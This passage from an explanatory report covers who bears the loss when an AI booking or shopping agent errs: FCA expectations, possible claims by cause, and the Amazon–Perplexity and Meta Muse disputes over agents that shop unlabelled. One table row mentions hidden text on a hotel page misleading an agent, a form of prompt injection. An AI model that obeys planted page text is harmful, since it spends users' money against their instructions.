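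The table does not include autonomy. An agent that arranges a loan may need an authorised company behind it even if the user approves every step, while an agent that compares fares without supervision may not need one. Later on, the FCA does expect regulated firms to understand how autonomous their systems are and to control the risks in real time. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even when another company supplied the AI.

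The FCA also asks banks and other firms that deal with customers' agents to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. They should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liability they would take on if they did. A UK bank that accepts these payments without answering those questions would be poorly prepared to respond when the Lisbon user calls.

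A licence also matters to the user after something goes wrong. Customers of an authorised firm can usually take a complaint about its regulated activities to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. If the FCA does not supervise the firm, they may have to go to court.

### How the cause changes the claim

The user's prospects depend mostly on why the agent bought the wrong room. These are reasonable predictions for a European user, not settled law:

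| What happened | Best claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The user never mentioned location or refunds | A goodwill refund | The agent broke no instruction |
| The user asked for a refundable room and the agent ignored it | Against the provider, for careless service | Proving the instruction and getting past the terms |
| The hotel's page described the room as refundable | Against the hotel, or a chargeback | Proving what the page displayed at the time |
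| Hidden text on the hotel's page misled the agent | Against the hotel | Finding the text before the hotel removes it |
| The agent paid twice after a dropped connection | Against the hotel, for a refund of the duplicate | The hotel may have reserved two rooms |
| A thief took over the account and used the agent | Against the bank, for an unauthorised payment | The bank may allege gross negligence |

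Several of these cases depend on records, most of which the provider holds. Its log may contain the request, the pages the agent read and the reason the agent gave for its choice. In the EU and the UK, users can ask for a copy of their personal data, normally free and within a month. The copy should include at least their own instructions. A signed mandate is better evidence, but only of the terms it contains. If the user wrote "refundable only" in the chat but the mandate left it out, the hotel and the bank can truthfully say they never received that instruction.

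Few people would sue over €170. Most users would complain once or twice and give up, so whoever has the money after the purchase, such as the hotel when a room is non-refundable, tends to keep it.

A provider could change this by promising to cover its agent's mistakes. If one booking in a hundred goes wrong and costs €170, the promise costs an average of €1.70 per booking, which a subscription or commission could pay for. The promise would also give the provider a reason to make the agent ask before non-refundable purchases. But some users would report a mistake when they had just changed their minds. The provider could limit the promise to breaches of written instructions, which would encourage users to write better instructions.

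### Shutting agents out

Sellers and banks can avoid many of these disputes by refusing to deal with agents. The leading US case concerns Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products couldn't use the Amazon store. Comet's agent shopped there anyway, without a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out.

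An appeals court overturned the order on 4 August. To win under the hacking law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity "accessed" its computers. Comet runs on the user's machine. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. Smith (2026) wrote for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that the user therefore accesses Amazon, with the agent's help.

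Amazon argued that the agent acts by itself under directions from Perplexity's servers, so its actions are Perplexity's. Perplexity compared the agent to a browser that fills in the customer's address, and argued that software has no intent apart from its user's. The court found that the agent does more than passively collect data, but still treated it as a tool, because the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer and the agent, however advanced, isn't a person.

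The judges also worried that if Perplexity had broken a criminal law by accessing the store, its users might have committed a crime by helping. The judges doubted that Congress had meant to expose someone buying household goods to criminal liability.

The same reasoning could work against a user in a dispute about payment. If the user is the one who enters the store, the user also appears to be the one who made the purchase. The court didn't extend its reasoning to purchases. Smith limited the decision to access under the hacking laws and to the facts before the court, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions in other ways, such as through a negligence claim.

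The decision may not protect agents that don't run on the shopper's own computer. With Muse, a machine in Meta's cloud, rather than the shopper's laptop, contacts the store. Amazon could argue that Meta accesses the store in a way that Perplexity didn't. Meta could reply that the user still gives the orders and that renting a computer shouldn't change who is shopping. The court expressly left open what would happen if a company had more control over its agent.

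Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then relied more on contracts. The court had noted that its decision didn't stop Amazon from controlling access through its terms of service. On 20 September Amazon began to block Muse with a message that unauthorised agents violate the conditions its customers have accepted. A day later it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing the company of misleading the appeals court.

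*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove the Amazon store from Muse and that Meta had declined. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already written that Muse can use passwords and payment details without seeing them.

Contract terms shift some of the risk to customers, because they accepted Amazon's conditions. A shopper who uses an agent despite those conditions could lose their account even if neither they nor the agent's maker has broken a hacking law. But breaking the terms doesn't necessarily undo a purchase. If a hotel's conditions ban agents but the hotel takes €170 from one and keeps the room ready, it would find it hard to argue later that there was no booking.

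Large US banks have also begun to block agents from customer accounts. Hale's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (2026) describes the discovery that prompted concern, and IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (2026) lists the banks' reasons as unauthorised transactions, security and liability for payments. Beliūnas names JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley, and adds that some of the banks involved are helping to design official access for Meta's agent. The banks seem to object less to agents in general than to agents that log in with a customer's password, because they can't tell such an agent from the customer or a thief.

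Under open banking rules, UK and EU banks must let authorised companies see a customer's payment account or start payments from it if the customer consents. They can refuse only for good reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access. An agent that logs in with the customer's password has no right to this access. To gain that right, its provider needs permission from the FCA or an EU regulator and must accept the duties that come with it.
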